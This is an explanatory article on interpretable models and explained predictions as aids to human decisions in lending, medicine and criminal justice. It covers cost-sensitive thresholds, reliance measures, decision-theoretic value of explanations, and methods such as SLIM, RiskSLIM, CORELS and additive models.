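# Interpretable Models and Explained Predictions as Aids to Human Decisions, and Their Limits

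## Predictions, decisions and the two ways of making a model understandable

A predictive model uses the known facts of a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has a disease, or whether a defendant will commit a crime while on bail. Developers use machine learning to fit the model to past cases, and a loan officer, doctor or judge then uses its estimate in making a decision. To use the estimate well, that person has to know when to believe it. Researchers have tried to help in two ways. Some build *interpretable models*, whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a short points table or a list of rules. Others train a complex model and then use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of its predictions. The claim that people decide better with a prediction they understand better needs its own evidence, because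 the decision depends on the person as well as on the model.

Lending is a good running example because the choice is simple, its costs are easy to state, and banks already use AI to help make it. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score borrowers and draft loan memos before a company's request reaches the bankers.

### From a score to an action

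The facts on a loan application are its *features*, written x. UCI's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, has 20 features for each person, including checking account status, loan length, credit history and time in the current job. The *outcome*, y, is whether the applicant turns out to be a good or a bad credit risk, which nobody knows when the decision is made. A model f turns the features into a *prediction*, written f(x) or ŷ, which here is the estimated probability that the applicant will default.

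The bank has to turn the probability of default into a decision to approve or refuse, so it needs a *threshold*, a level of risk above which it refuses. The right threshold depends on the *loss*, the cost of each kind of mistake. The German dataset assigns a cost of 5 to approving a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 to a correct choice. If the probability of default is p, approving costs 5p on average and refusing costs 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when 5p is larger than 1 − p, which is when p is above 1/6.

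So an applicant with a 25% risk of default is three times as likely to repay as to default, but the bank should still refuse the loan, because the expected loss is 0.75 for refusing and 1.25 for approving. A program with a 50% cutoff would approve it. Many programs use that cutoff unless someone changes the setting. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, uses this same dataset to warn that 50% is probably not the best choice. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) had earlier stated the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost given the probability of each outcome.

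Elkan also found a mistake in the German costs. A refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries for refusal should be equal, but in the dataset they are 1 and 0. Measured from the bank's position before the decision, a repaid loan is worth +1, a default −5 and any refusal 0. These corrected figures leave the threshold at 1/6 but change the calculated difference between groups of customers. Elkan compared four borrowers who all repay with a group containing one customer of each type (approved and repaid, approved and defaulted, wrongly refused, rightly refused). The bank is 8 units better off with the four who repay, but the dataset's costs put the difference at 6.

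*Predictive accuracy*, the share of predictions that turn out right, does not account for any of this. Ten wrong approvals and ten wrong refusals lower accuracy by the same amount, but under the German costs the approvals lose the bank 50 and the refusals 10. Good predictions therefore do not guarantee good decisions, even before a person is involved.

### Why a person keeps the final say

If a probability and a table of costs are enough to determine the action, a computer could apply the threshold by itself. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft in which banks expect AI to make key credit decisions autonomously, though SAS and Microsoft both sell AI software and have an interest in the result. Most research, however, has studied systems in which a person makes the final decision after receiving the machine's input. *When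 combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found this arrangement in more than 95% of the human–AI systems.

One reason to keep a person involved in the decision is *private information*, facts that the human has and the model lacks. The applicant may have told the officer about a new job that starts next month. The form has no box for this, so training the model further on the same features will not supply it. The notation in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) includes such information by giving the human a second set of features in addition to the model's, as when a clinician can see the patient and the model has only the record.

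Somebody also has to be accountable for refusing someone credit. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* lists human oversight among the work organisations must finish before the high-risk rules apply. For credit scoring, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). However, responsibility does not strictly require a person in every decision. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider it more important to retain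 overall accountability.

Models also raise concerns about safety and fairness. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, pointed out that models of that time picked up bias from their training data and had trouble with cases unlike those in that data. Bias in credit models is still easy to find. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, trained several models on 20,000 applications to a lender in southern Europe. A simple, readable model scored 0.734 on a standard measure of accuracy (the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer). Its disparate-impact ratio, the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group divided by the rate for other applicants, was 0.67. A neural network was more accurate, at 0.792, but its decisions were less equal, with a ratio of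 0.58.

This is a good reason to check the model, but a weaker reason to think a loan officer should do the checking. Alcarva raised the ratio to 0.85 without a human reviewer by reweighting the training data, which lowered accuracy by about one point. The readable model was also unfair, even though it did not use the sensitive attributes.

### Readable models and explained predictions

The argument for readable models is that experts can use their knowledge of a field to criticise a model if they can see what it does. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, made this case for medicine, education and the courts. Their models are sets of separate if-then rules, and their training procedure rewards both accuracy and rules that are few, short and non-overlapping. When they asked people what the model would predict, participants were 17% more accurate and 22% faster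 than with an older rule format. This is evidence that participants understood the model, but they did not use the rules to diagnose patients or set bail, so the study does not show whether the rules would have improved those decisions.

Post-hoc explanation is meant for models that are too complex to read, as many of the most accurate ones are. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which can explain a prediction from any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the case in question. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can compare this with what she knows of the disease and accept or reject the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*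 (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee also point out that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a second, simpler model to stand in for it. Because the simpler model can be wrong about the original, an explanation also has to be checked for *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it describes what the model does.

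Explanations also differ in scope. The officer deciding on one application needs a *local* explanation of what drove that score, while the bank choosing whether to deploy the model needs a *global* explanation of how it behaves in general. A short rule list provides both, but a LIME explanation is only local, which isn't enough for the bank because a feature can matter a great deal for one applicant and little across all of them, or the reverse. Ribeiro and his co-authors gave a view of the whole model by selecting a set of representative predictions and explaining each.

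In one example, a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of posts held back from training. Explanations of its predictions revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, so its accuracy would not have carried over to other text. These explanations helped someone judge the model before using it, but that does not establish that explanations would help an officer who decides hundreds of applications a month.

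Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, later proposed three standards for interpretations: how accurate the model's predictions are, how accurately the interpretation describes the model, and how relevant the interpretation is to a human audience. Although the third standard concerns the reader, an interpretation could do well on all three without changing the reader's decisions.

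### The human decision as a function

To talk about those decisions precisely, Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, treat the person as a function too. Write a for the action, e for the explanation and h for whatever process the person uses to get from what she sees to what she does. Then

a = h(x, ŷ, e)

and if the person has private information s, it becomes one more input to h. Nothing in the notation requires h to be sensible or consistent. It may include habits, fatigue, and a dislike of being told what to do.

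Let t(ŷ) be the action that the threshold prescribes for a prediction, and ℓ(y, a) the loss from action a when the outcome is y. Developers usually choose f to minimize the average of ℓ(y, t(f(x))). But the bank's average loss is the average of ℓ(y, a), where a = h(x, f(x), e). The two averages are sure to agree if the officer always follows the threshold, but then she adds nothing. If she sometimes departs from it, lowering the developers' average no longer guarantees a lower loss for the bank.

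Hilgard and her colleagues measured the difference on real loans, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. Online workers with no advice made the right choice on 57.5% of applications. Workers who saw a model's predicted probability of repayment reached 70%. The model alone reached 73%, so some workers were overruling it and making worse decisions as a result.

How often people follow a model is a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where the model is right two times out of three and people follow it two times out of three. If the model is wrong about one of three applications, an officer who overrules it on that one gets all three right, while an officer who overrules it on one of the others gets only one right. Both follow the model equally often, but the first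 officer's accuracy is 100% and the second's is 33.3%.

*Overreliance* is following a wrong prediction, and *underreliance* is rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. An officer may distrust the scoring system but have to use it anyway, or trust it completely and never check it. Asking officers how much they trust the system therefore does not show whether they follow it at the right moments.

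Researchers count these errors differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme from Schemmer and colleagues, in which participants answer once before seeing the advice and once after. Participants overrely only if they switch from a right answer to the model's wrong one. If a loan officer was already about to approve a bad loan when the model recommended approval, she overrelied under the looser definition but not under the stricter one, because the advice didn't change her decision. Overreliance rates from studies that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

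A human working with a machine shows *augmentation* if the two together do better than the human alone, and *complementarity* if they do better than either alone. The loan workers above showed augmentation without complementarity, since their 70% with the machine beat their 57.5% alone but fell short of the machine's 73%. Vaccaro and her co-authors cite an experiment on classifying pictures of birds that showed both. People alone were right 81% of the time, the machine alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

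Augmentation is easy to achieve when the machine's predictions are better than people's, because people can copy them. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, legal and ethical considerations aside, anyone would then involve a human. Complementarity is therefore the more informative test where full automation is an option. Augmentation is still useful where the law or private information keeps a person in charge.

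### Two objections to "predict, then explain"

Hilgard and her colleagues raise two objections to both readable models and post-hoc explanations. The first is that when the machine predicts and then explains its prediction, the person is left to audit an expert's work. People who lose agency in this way become reluctant to adopt predictions and sometimes go against them, and the joint performance of human and machine declines over time. The second objection, which the researchers consider more important, is that these methods cannot adapt to how people use predictions. The methods therefore cannot correct for *systematic human errors*, mistakes that people make in a predictable direction, or take advantage of what people do well.

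The complaint about auditors is a psychological claim that could hold in one workplace and fail in another. The complaint about adaptation follows from the formulas, at least for models trained in the usual way, because the developers' goal does not include h. If a bank's officers are too lenient on small loan requests, the bank can retrain its model every year on new repayment records, but nothing in that procedure will push the scores, or the way the screen presents them, towards offsetting the leniency. Decision sets have the same problem, since their training rewards accuracy and certain properties of the rules (their number, length and overlap), not the quality of anyone's decisions.

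Explanations may still help. The explanation e is one of the inputs to h, so it can change what the officer does, and a good one might make her notice her own leniency. But the training never measured the explanation's effect on her decisions, so any such benefit would come from luck or the designer's good judgement.

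## Defining the decision and checking whether an explanation could improve it

Before showing an explanation to anyone, a designer can work out how much it could improve decisions at most, and skip the experiment if the answer is close to zero. Guo and colleagues set out a way to do this using statistical decision theory. They measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions in a particular task, so the first step is to define the task.

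### Writing down the task

A *decision task* consists of a list of actions, a list of possible states of the world, a payoff u(a, y) for taking action a when the state is y, and a probability distribution. The distribution specifies how often each state occurs and how the states relate to the information the decision maker sees. People tend to forget it, but without it we can't calculate how well a decision maker should do on average.

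Guo and colleagues consider a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it finds nothing, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease. If the patient's risk is p, a biopsy scores p on average, so the doctor should order one when p is above 0.5.

One explanation can serve several tasks. A loan officer who sees a list of the features that lowered an applicant's score must decide whether to approve the loan. If refused, the applicant may get the same list, but she must decide which changes to make to her finances, and her payoff depends on how close they bring her to approval. The list might help her a lot even if it is useless to the officer. Jessica Hullman complains in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that many papers on explanation, perhaps most,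 never clearly state the task the explanation is for.

### What an ideal reasoner could gain

Imagine a doctor who knows the whole distribution, never miscalculates and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. No such doctor exists, but nobody with the same information can beat her on average. If v is what she sees about a case, her average payoff is

R(v) = the average over v of [the maximum over a of E(u(a, y) | v)]

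For each thing she might see, she finds the best action and its expected payoff, and R(v) is the average of those payoffs. Guo and colleagues call this the *rational benchmark*. If she sees nothing about the individual patient, she has to treat everyone alike, and the best she can do is the *baseline*

R(∅) = the maximum over a of E(u(a, y))

Suppose the average risk is 0.4. A biopsy for everyone pays 0.4 and a biopsy for nobody pays 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5. Now suppose the features x reveal that half the patients have a risk of 0.7 and the other half a risk of 0.1. The ideal doctor orders biopsies for the high-risk half, which pays 0.7 each, and leaves the others alone, which pays 0.5 each. The benchmark is the average of the two, 0.6. The *theoretic value* of an explanation is the gap between benchmark and baseline:

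theoretic value = R(x) − R(∅) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

So if doctors currently leave every patient alone, no explanation of these features, however good, can gain them more than 0.1 per patient.

This number is sensitive to the payoffs. The first version of the paper had the same patients and scans but different payoffs: 0 for finding disease, −100 for an unnecessary biopsy and −10 for no biopsy. Under those payoffs, a biopsy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 90%. Neither group's risk is close to that, so the ideal doctor never orders a biopsy, whatever the features are, and the information is worth nothing.

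That is a practical problem because people often disagree about payoffs. For instance, doctors may worry more about missing a disease in a young patient than in an old one. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the information's value under a family of payoff rules and reporting the lowest result. In the example, if everyone agrees that leaving a patient alone is worth between 0.3 and 0.6, the information is worth at least 0.05. If leaving a patient alone might be worth less than 0.1 or more than 0.7, the lowest value of the information is zero.

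Some reasons for explaining a decision are hard to express as a payoff. One reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that the model scored an applicant low because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer approves the loan anyway. She may do worse on repayments, but by her own standards she has not made a mistake. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the stated payoff is wrong. Another reader argued that doctors who are legally responsible for a decision may refuse to use a tool they cannot review, even an accurate one. This case seems easier to accommodate, because if doctors adopt a good tool because of its explanations, researchers can measure the improvement in their decisions.

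### Why an explanation adds nothing for the ideal reasoner

The formula for the theoretic value contains the features but not the explanation, which looks odd in a definition of what an explanation is worth. The reason is the paper's Proposition 1. Writing ŷ for the model's prediction and e for the explanation,

R(x, ŷ, e) = R(x, ŷ)

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If someone can produce one signal from another without learning anything more about the state, the new signal cannot be worth more than the original, whatever the payoffs are. A method such as SHAP or LIME calculates its explanation from the features and the prediction. Anyone who has those can run the method herself, so adding the explanation cannot make them worth more. It cannot make them worth less either, because she can ignore it. The features and prediction are therefore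 worth the same with or without the explanation.

The same argument applies to the prediction, since the model calculates it from the features. An ideal doctor who has the patient's features already knows that his risk is 0.7, so neither the model's score nor a coloured map of the scan changes her mind.

Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this makes the upper limit a property of the task, not of the method. Replacing LIME with SHAP, or even with a perfectly faithful method yet to be invented, does not change the limit. An explanation can therefore help only by correcting ways in which people fall short of the ideal doctor. New methods are usually justified by mathematical guarantees about the explanation. Such guarantees may be worth having, but they do not establish that the people who get the explanation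 have a shortcoming it can fix.

So a designer needs some account of what her users get wrong. Guo and colleagues describe a few possibilities. A doctor may get less information from a scan than it contains, and an explanation can help her if it is easier to use than the scan. Another doctor may know the odds but choose erratically because she is tired or rushed. She can compare the model's reasons with her own knowledge and rely on the prediction more when they match. Someone who knows nothing about the disease or the model's record can't make that comparison, so a list of important features doesn't help him. He needs to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be right.

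All of this assumes that the person can see all the model's inputs. A credit model may use credit bureau records that never appear on the officer's screen. The proposition then no longer applies, because the officer cannot work out the explanation for herself. If the explanation lists two missed payments last spring, she learns something new, and even an ideal reasoner in her position could make a better decision with it. The gain could be larger if she also has private information. Suppose the applicant has told her that he was in hospital last spring. From the score alone, she could not tell whether the missed payments had counted against him. The explanation shows that they did, so she can discount them.

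R(x) is also no longer an upper limit, because the officer has private information that is not in x. Guo and colleagues check for such information by using people's past decisions as a signal. If an ideal reasoner does better with both x and a person's decision d on a case than with x alone, the person must have known something that was not in the features.

### What people could gain and what they do gain

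A high theoretic value is not enough to justify an experiment, because people may already be using the information. The *human-complementary value* measures what is left over:

human-complementary value = R(x, d) − R(d)

Here d is the decision people make without the explanation. The formula assumes that whatever people know eventually shows up in their decisions.

Suppose that, without an explanation, a doctor orders biopsies for 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones. The average risk is 0.58 among the patients she selects and 0.22 among the rest. An ideal reasoner who could see only her decisions would follow them and score 0.54. If the reasoner could also see the features, it would score 0.6. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.06, and the other 0.04 of the theoretic value is already in her decisions. In an example about house prices, Guo and colleagues found that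 knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal reasoner's pricing error by 24.2 percentage points if it started with nothing, but by only 9 points if it already had a person's estimate.

The *behavioural value* is the improvement that real people achieve. Researchers randomly assign people to decide with or without the explanation and compare their average payoffs:

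behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

If the explanation leads the doctor to select 90% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk ones, her score rises from 0.54 to 0.57. The gain of 0.03 is small, but it is half of the 0.06 that the explanation could have added.

The behavioural value can be negative if the explanation misleads people. It can also be larger than the theoretic value, because the baseline assumes someone who at least picks the best fixed action, and real people sometimes don't. For example, a doctor who orders a biopsy for every patient scores 0.4, which is worse than the baseline. If an explanation led her to decide as the ideal doctor would, she would gain 0.2, twice the theoretic value.

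It therefore makes sense to calculate the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and to recruit participants only if both are reasonably large. This should prevent many wasted experiments. However, the human-complementary value can miss systematic human errors, because it measures the information in people's judgements and not how well they act on it. Suppose a doctor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but underestimates risk, so that she puts the high-risk patients at 0.45 instead of 0.7. She orders no biopsies and scores 0.5. Because her estimates separate the groups, an ideal reasoner who saw them could score 0.6. The human-complementary value is therefore zero, which suggests that the features have nothing to add, even though she is missing the entire possible gain of 0.1. A low value is a good reason to doubt that an explanation will help people by giving them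 more information, but it might still help them by correcting a bias.

Some evidence suggests that the measure is useful despite this. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with models that differed in how much they added to human judgement. People improved more over working alone when the model had more to add. The paper also adapts SHAP to show how each feature contributes to the part of a prediction's value that people's own decisions miss. Participants who saw this version alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than those who saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation.

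### Two older studies and two new examples

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from two well-known experiments. In one, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was right 87% of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so a gain of 0.10 means ten more right answers in every hundred. The comparison is with people who saw only the model's prediction.

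| What people saw besides the prediction | Behavioural value |
|---|---|
| The words that mattered most to the model, highlighted | 0.10 |
| Similar reviews with known answers | 0.08 |
| Words highlighted at random | 0.07 |

The random highlighting in the last row contains no information about the model's reasons, but it achieved most of the gain. Lai and Tan found that it made people agree with the model more often. People working alone on this task did no better than chance, so almost anything that made them follow the model would improve their scores. That leaves roughly 0.03 of the 0.10 gain to attribute to the information in the real highlighting.

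The other experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), had a model that was about as accurate as the people. Guo and colleagues used its data on sentiment classification, in which people decide whether a review is positive or negative. In these data, the behavioural value of explanations was about zero.

The framework gives a reason to expect this. The text of a review is very informative about its sentiment, so the theoretic value is high, but most people can tell a favourable review from a hostile one by reading it. Their answers already contain most of that information, so little human-complementary value is left. Fake reviews are the opposite case, since people's unaided answers contained almost no information. On sentiment, people also had less to gain from agreeing with the model. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more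 likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong, and this extra agreement does not improve accuracy when the model is no better than the person. The null result on sentiment and the gain on fake reviews are therefore both weak evidence about whether explanations help in general.

The ceilings in these reanalyses are less firm than those in the biopsy example. No two reviews are identical, so an ideal reasoner who had seen the answers could memorise them and score 100%. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues sorted similar reviews into groups and kept only groupings that worked almost as well on cases held back from the calculation. But the participants had read the full reviews, which contain more information than the group labels. Guo and colleagues warn that the ideal reasoner's score may therefore not be an upper limit, and they recommend that future experiments show participants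 the same simplified information used in the calculation. They also had to reconstruct the explanations for the fake reviews, because the dataset did not include the ones that participants saw. Neither problem affects the measured gains, which are based on the participants' actual decisions.

The paper adds a medical example that uses hospital chest X-rays and the biopsy payoffs from above. The disease is heart dysfunction, which the researchers determined from blood tests, and the explanations include LIME, SHAP and similar past cases. They estimate the potential gain at about 0.12. The researchers generated the decisions with a rule-based program that used the findings in radiologists' reports, rather than collecting them from doctors, so the figure depends on how well the program imitates a doctor. The example is better evidence that the method can handle real medical data than that doctors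 need the explanations.

The last example concerns auditing a language model. The researchers trained one model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. A third language model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the auditor and had to judge from a prompt and a model's reply whether that model had been trained on the toxic comments. In some cases it also saw descriptions, which it had written itself, of the strongest patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model's internal activity. These descriptions gained between 0.00 and 0.04. They might help human auditors more than they helped Qwen, or less.

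### When participants cannot work out the right answer

Only an experiment can measure the behavioural value, but Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers often judge participants' decisions without having fully explained the task to them. They propose that researchers should call those decisions biased only if an ideal reasoner, seeing only what the participants saw, could have worked out the best response.

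The best response can also turn out badly. If getting wet is twice as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, someone who hears a 40% forecast of rain is right to take an umbrella, just as the bank was right to refuse an applicant who would probably have repaid. A researcher who scores this choice by whether it rained will mark it wrong 60% of the time.

Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment about booking flights to show how a study can go wrong. Participants see the details of a flight, a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and a number described as the model's confidence. They know that the model is 80% accurate and that each wrong choice costs them 50 cents. Nobody tells them how often flights are delayed, or exactly what the confidence number measures. The researchers find that participants who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often,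 and conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

Without the delay rate, participants have no way to know whether to book or avoid a flight that the model predicts will be delayed. Suppose the model is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are delayed, it will predict a delay for 8 of those and for 18 of the punctual ones. Only 31% of the flights it flags will then be late, so participants should book them. If 50 in 100 are delayed, 80% of the flagged flights will be late, and participants should avoid them.

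Hullman and colleagues then checked 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their definition applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition to identify the best response, and three more did so in some conditions. Another four reported too little detail to tell. Only seven of the 39 evaluated participants by the same rule that determined their pay, and 14 paid a flat rate, which gives participants no particular reason to aim for what the researchers measure.

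One could object that this standard is too strict, because people know something about flights from ordinary life and a realistic experiment should let them use it. The researchers reply that such an experiment also tests whether participants' beliefs about flights happen to match the chosen dataset, so someone whose beliefs are reasonable but different will look biased. This seems right for claims about bias. A mismatch matters less in a study that only aims to describe what people do, and Hullman and colleagues accept such studies.

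They also accept that a properly randomised experiment can still establish cause and effect. If people who receive an explanation make more accurate decisions than people who do not, the explanation made the difference, even if neither group fully understood the task. The behavioural values above therefore still hold, but researchers cannot conclude from them that people in either group were irrational. With a fully specified task, researchers could also look for the source of the losses. People might start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, fail to update their beliefs properly, or choose badly given what they believe.

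The criticism particularly affects how to interpret overreliance figures. If a model is right 87% of the time and a person cannot tell which predictions are wrong, her best policy is to follow all of them. A study that counts the wrong predictions she follows will then report complete overreliance, although she could not have done better. The count accurately describes what she did, but it is evidence of bias only if she had the information to identify the wrong predictions.

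It also offers another reading of the fake-review experiment. The comparison group saw the model's predictions but weren't told its accuracy, so they didn't know how far to trust it. When Lai and Tan told people the model was 87% accurate, without explaining its predictions, they got 74.6% of the reviews right, slightly more than the 72.5% people got with the highlighted words. Much of the explanations' apparent benefit may have come from making up for the missing accuracy figure.

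## Building a model simple enough to read

A readable model doesn't need a separate explanation, which could misdescribe it. To build a readable model, developers restrict its form before training, for instance to a score that adds up a few whole-number points or to a handful of if-then rules. They then search for the most accurate model of that form. This search can be harder than training a complex model, and the restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat.

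### Points tables

A *scoring system* gives a small whole number of points for each fact about a case, and the user adds them up. Doctors have developed hundreds of these tables, and criminologists have used them since at least 1928. A loan officer might have this one:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | −3 |
| Past default | +2 |
| High debt | +1 |
| New job | +1 |

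She converts the total t to a risk of default with the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

An applicant with all three facts against him has t = 1 and a risk of 73%. A past default alone gives t = −1, or 27%, and high debt alone gives t = −2, or 12%. Under the German costs the bank should refuse anyone whose risk is above 1/6, so the officer refuses whenever t is −1 or higher.

The table also helps her use private information. An applicant with high debt and a new job has t = −1, so she would normally refuse him. But if she knows that the "new job" is a promotion at the same firm, she can leave out that point, and the risk falls to 12%.

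Panels of doctors have often chosen the points themselves, as they did for CHADS₂, a common table for stroke risk. Other tables come from fitting a statistical model and rounding its coefficients. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, replaced both practices with a direct search for the best points. Their method, SLIM, minimises

share of cases misclassified + C × number of features used

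Every point value must be a whole number in a fixed range, such as −10 to 10. The developer sets C, the amount of accuracy they will give up to drop one feature. If C is 0.01, a feature stays in the table only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Developers can also add hard limits, such as a maximum false positive rate. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey of the field, cites a running time of under ten minutes for 1,922 cases.

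A SLIM table gives a yes or no, not a probability, and works well only for the balance of errors it was trained on. A bank would need a new table if the costs of its errors changed. RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) introduced in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, produces tables that give probabilities, like the loan officer's, so users can set the threshold later. It replaces SLIM's measure of error, the share of misclassified cases, with the *logistic loss*, a penalty that grows as the table gives a higher probability to the wrong outcome.

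This matters because a common shortcut for making points tables distorts the risks. Developers fit an ordinary model, multiply its coefficients so that the largest is 5, and round them. Multiplying keeps applicants in the same order but changes their probabilities. If the bank doubled every number in the table above, an applicant with only a past default would go from t = −1 to t = −2. His stated risk would fall from 27% to 12%, and the officer would approve him.

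Ustun and Rudin compared the methods on data about released prisoners, using at most five features to predict who would be arrested again. The shortcut ranked people almost as well as RiskSLIM, scoring 0.692 against 0.699 on the ranking measure that Alcarva used for credit models. But a designer who checked only the ranking would miss that the shortcut's stated risks were wrong by 24.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM.

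RiskSLIM can also prove that no better table exists within the limits, though not always quickly. Given 20 minutes per dataset, it finished the proof on two of six. On a dataset of spam emails, it showed only that no allowed table could lower the objective by more than 27.8%.

The resulting tables can be very short. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) used RiskSLIM to predict reoffending within two years. The table for Broward County, Florida, gave one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four earlier misdemeanour charges, and having faced a charge in the last three years. The Kentucky table used only past arrests, giving one point for at least two, another for at least three and another for at least five.

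### Rules and trees

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced one for the same outcome in Broward County:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new arrest.
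- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On these data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs.

The algorithm behind the list, CORELS, minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can skip most of them because rules added to the end of a list can't correct the mistakes of earlier rules. Say λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and gets 30% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.33. If another list starts with two rules that already get 32% of all cases wrong, its total will be at least 0.34 whatever rules follow. CORELS therefore discards every list that starts with those two rules. When no lists are left to try, the best one found is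 certain to have the lowest total on the training data. If it isn't accurate enough, the developers know that the problem is the restriction, not the search.

Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists don't account for one kind of mistake being worse than the other. This is a serious limitation for a bank with the German costs, which can't correct it by moving a threshold because a list gives no probabilities. The researchers say the mistakes could be weighted differently, but they did not do so in this version.

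In the decision sets of Lakkaraju and her co-authors, the rules have no fixed order. Each rule stands alone, so a reader can check it without remembering the others. In a list, by contrast, the last line applies only to people whom no earlier rule covers. Two rules in a decision set can fit the same person and disagree, so the training discourages overlap.

A *decision tree* is a set of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Older programs choose the questions one by one and never revise the early ones, so the tree may be much larger than necessary. Newer methods look for the best small tree as a whole, with an objective like that of CORELS, but counting leaves (the tree's end points) instead of rules. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) points out that rule lists can be more compact than trees, because a list can express more than a tree of the same size, measured by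 the depth of the tree or the length of the list's longest rule.

### Curves, and the asthma patients

Points and rules treat features such as age crudely, since a person is either over the line or under it. A *generalised additive model* gives each feature a curve:

t = starting score + f₁(age) + f₂(debt) + f₃(income) + …

The same formula as before converts the total into a probability. To see how age affects the risk, a user looks at the chart of f₁. A points table is a special case in which every curve is a set of steps. Training fits the curves to the data, with each term restricted to one feature. *Explainable boosting machines* also allow some terms to combine two features, and a user can view each of these terms as a coloured grid. They build the curves from many very small trees. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists these machines among the readable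 models accurate enough for lenders to consider.

The best-known case for such models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but another team member's method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

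The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive. The project decided against using the neural networks on patients because they had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

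Caruana and colleagues later trained additive models on pneumonia data and found the asthma pattern again, this time as a term on a chart. Clinicians can delete such a term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because the model could then learn part of the same pattern from related features, such as other lung problems.

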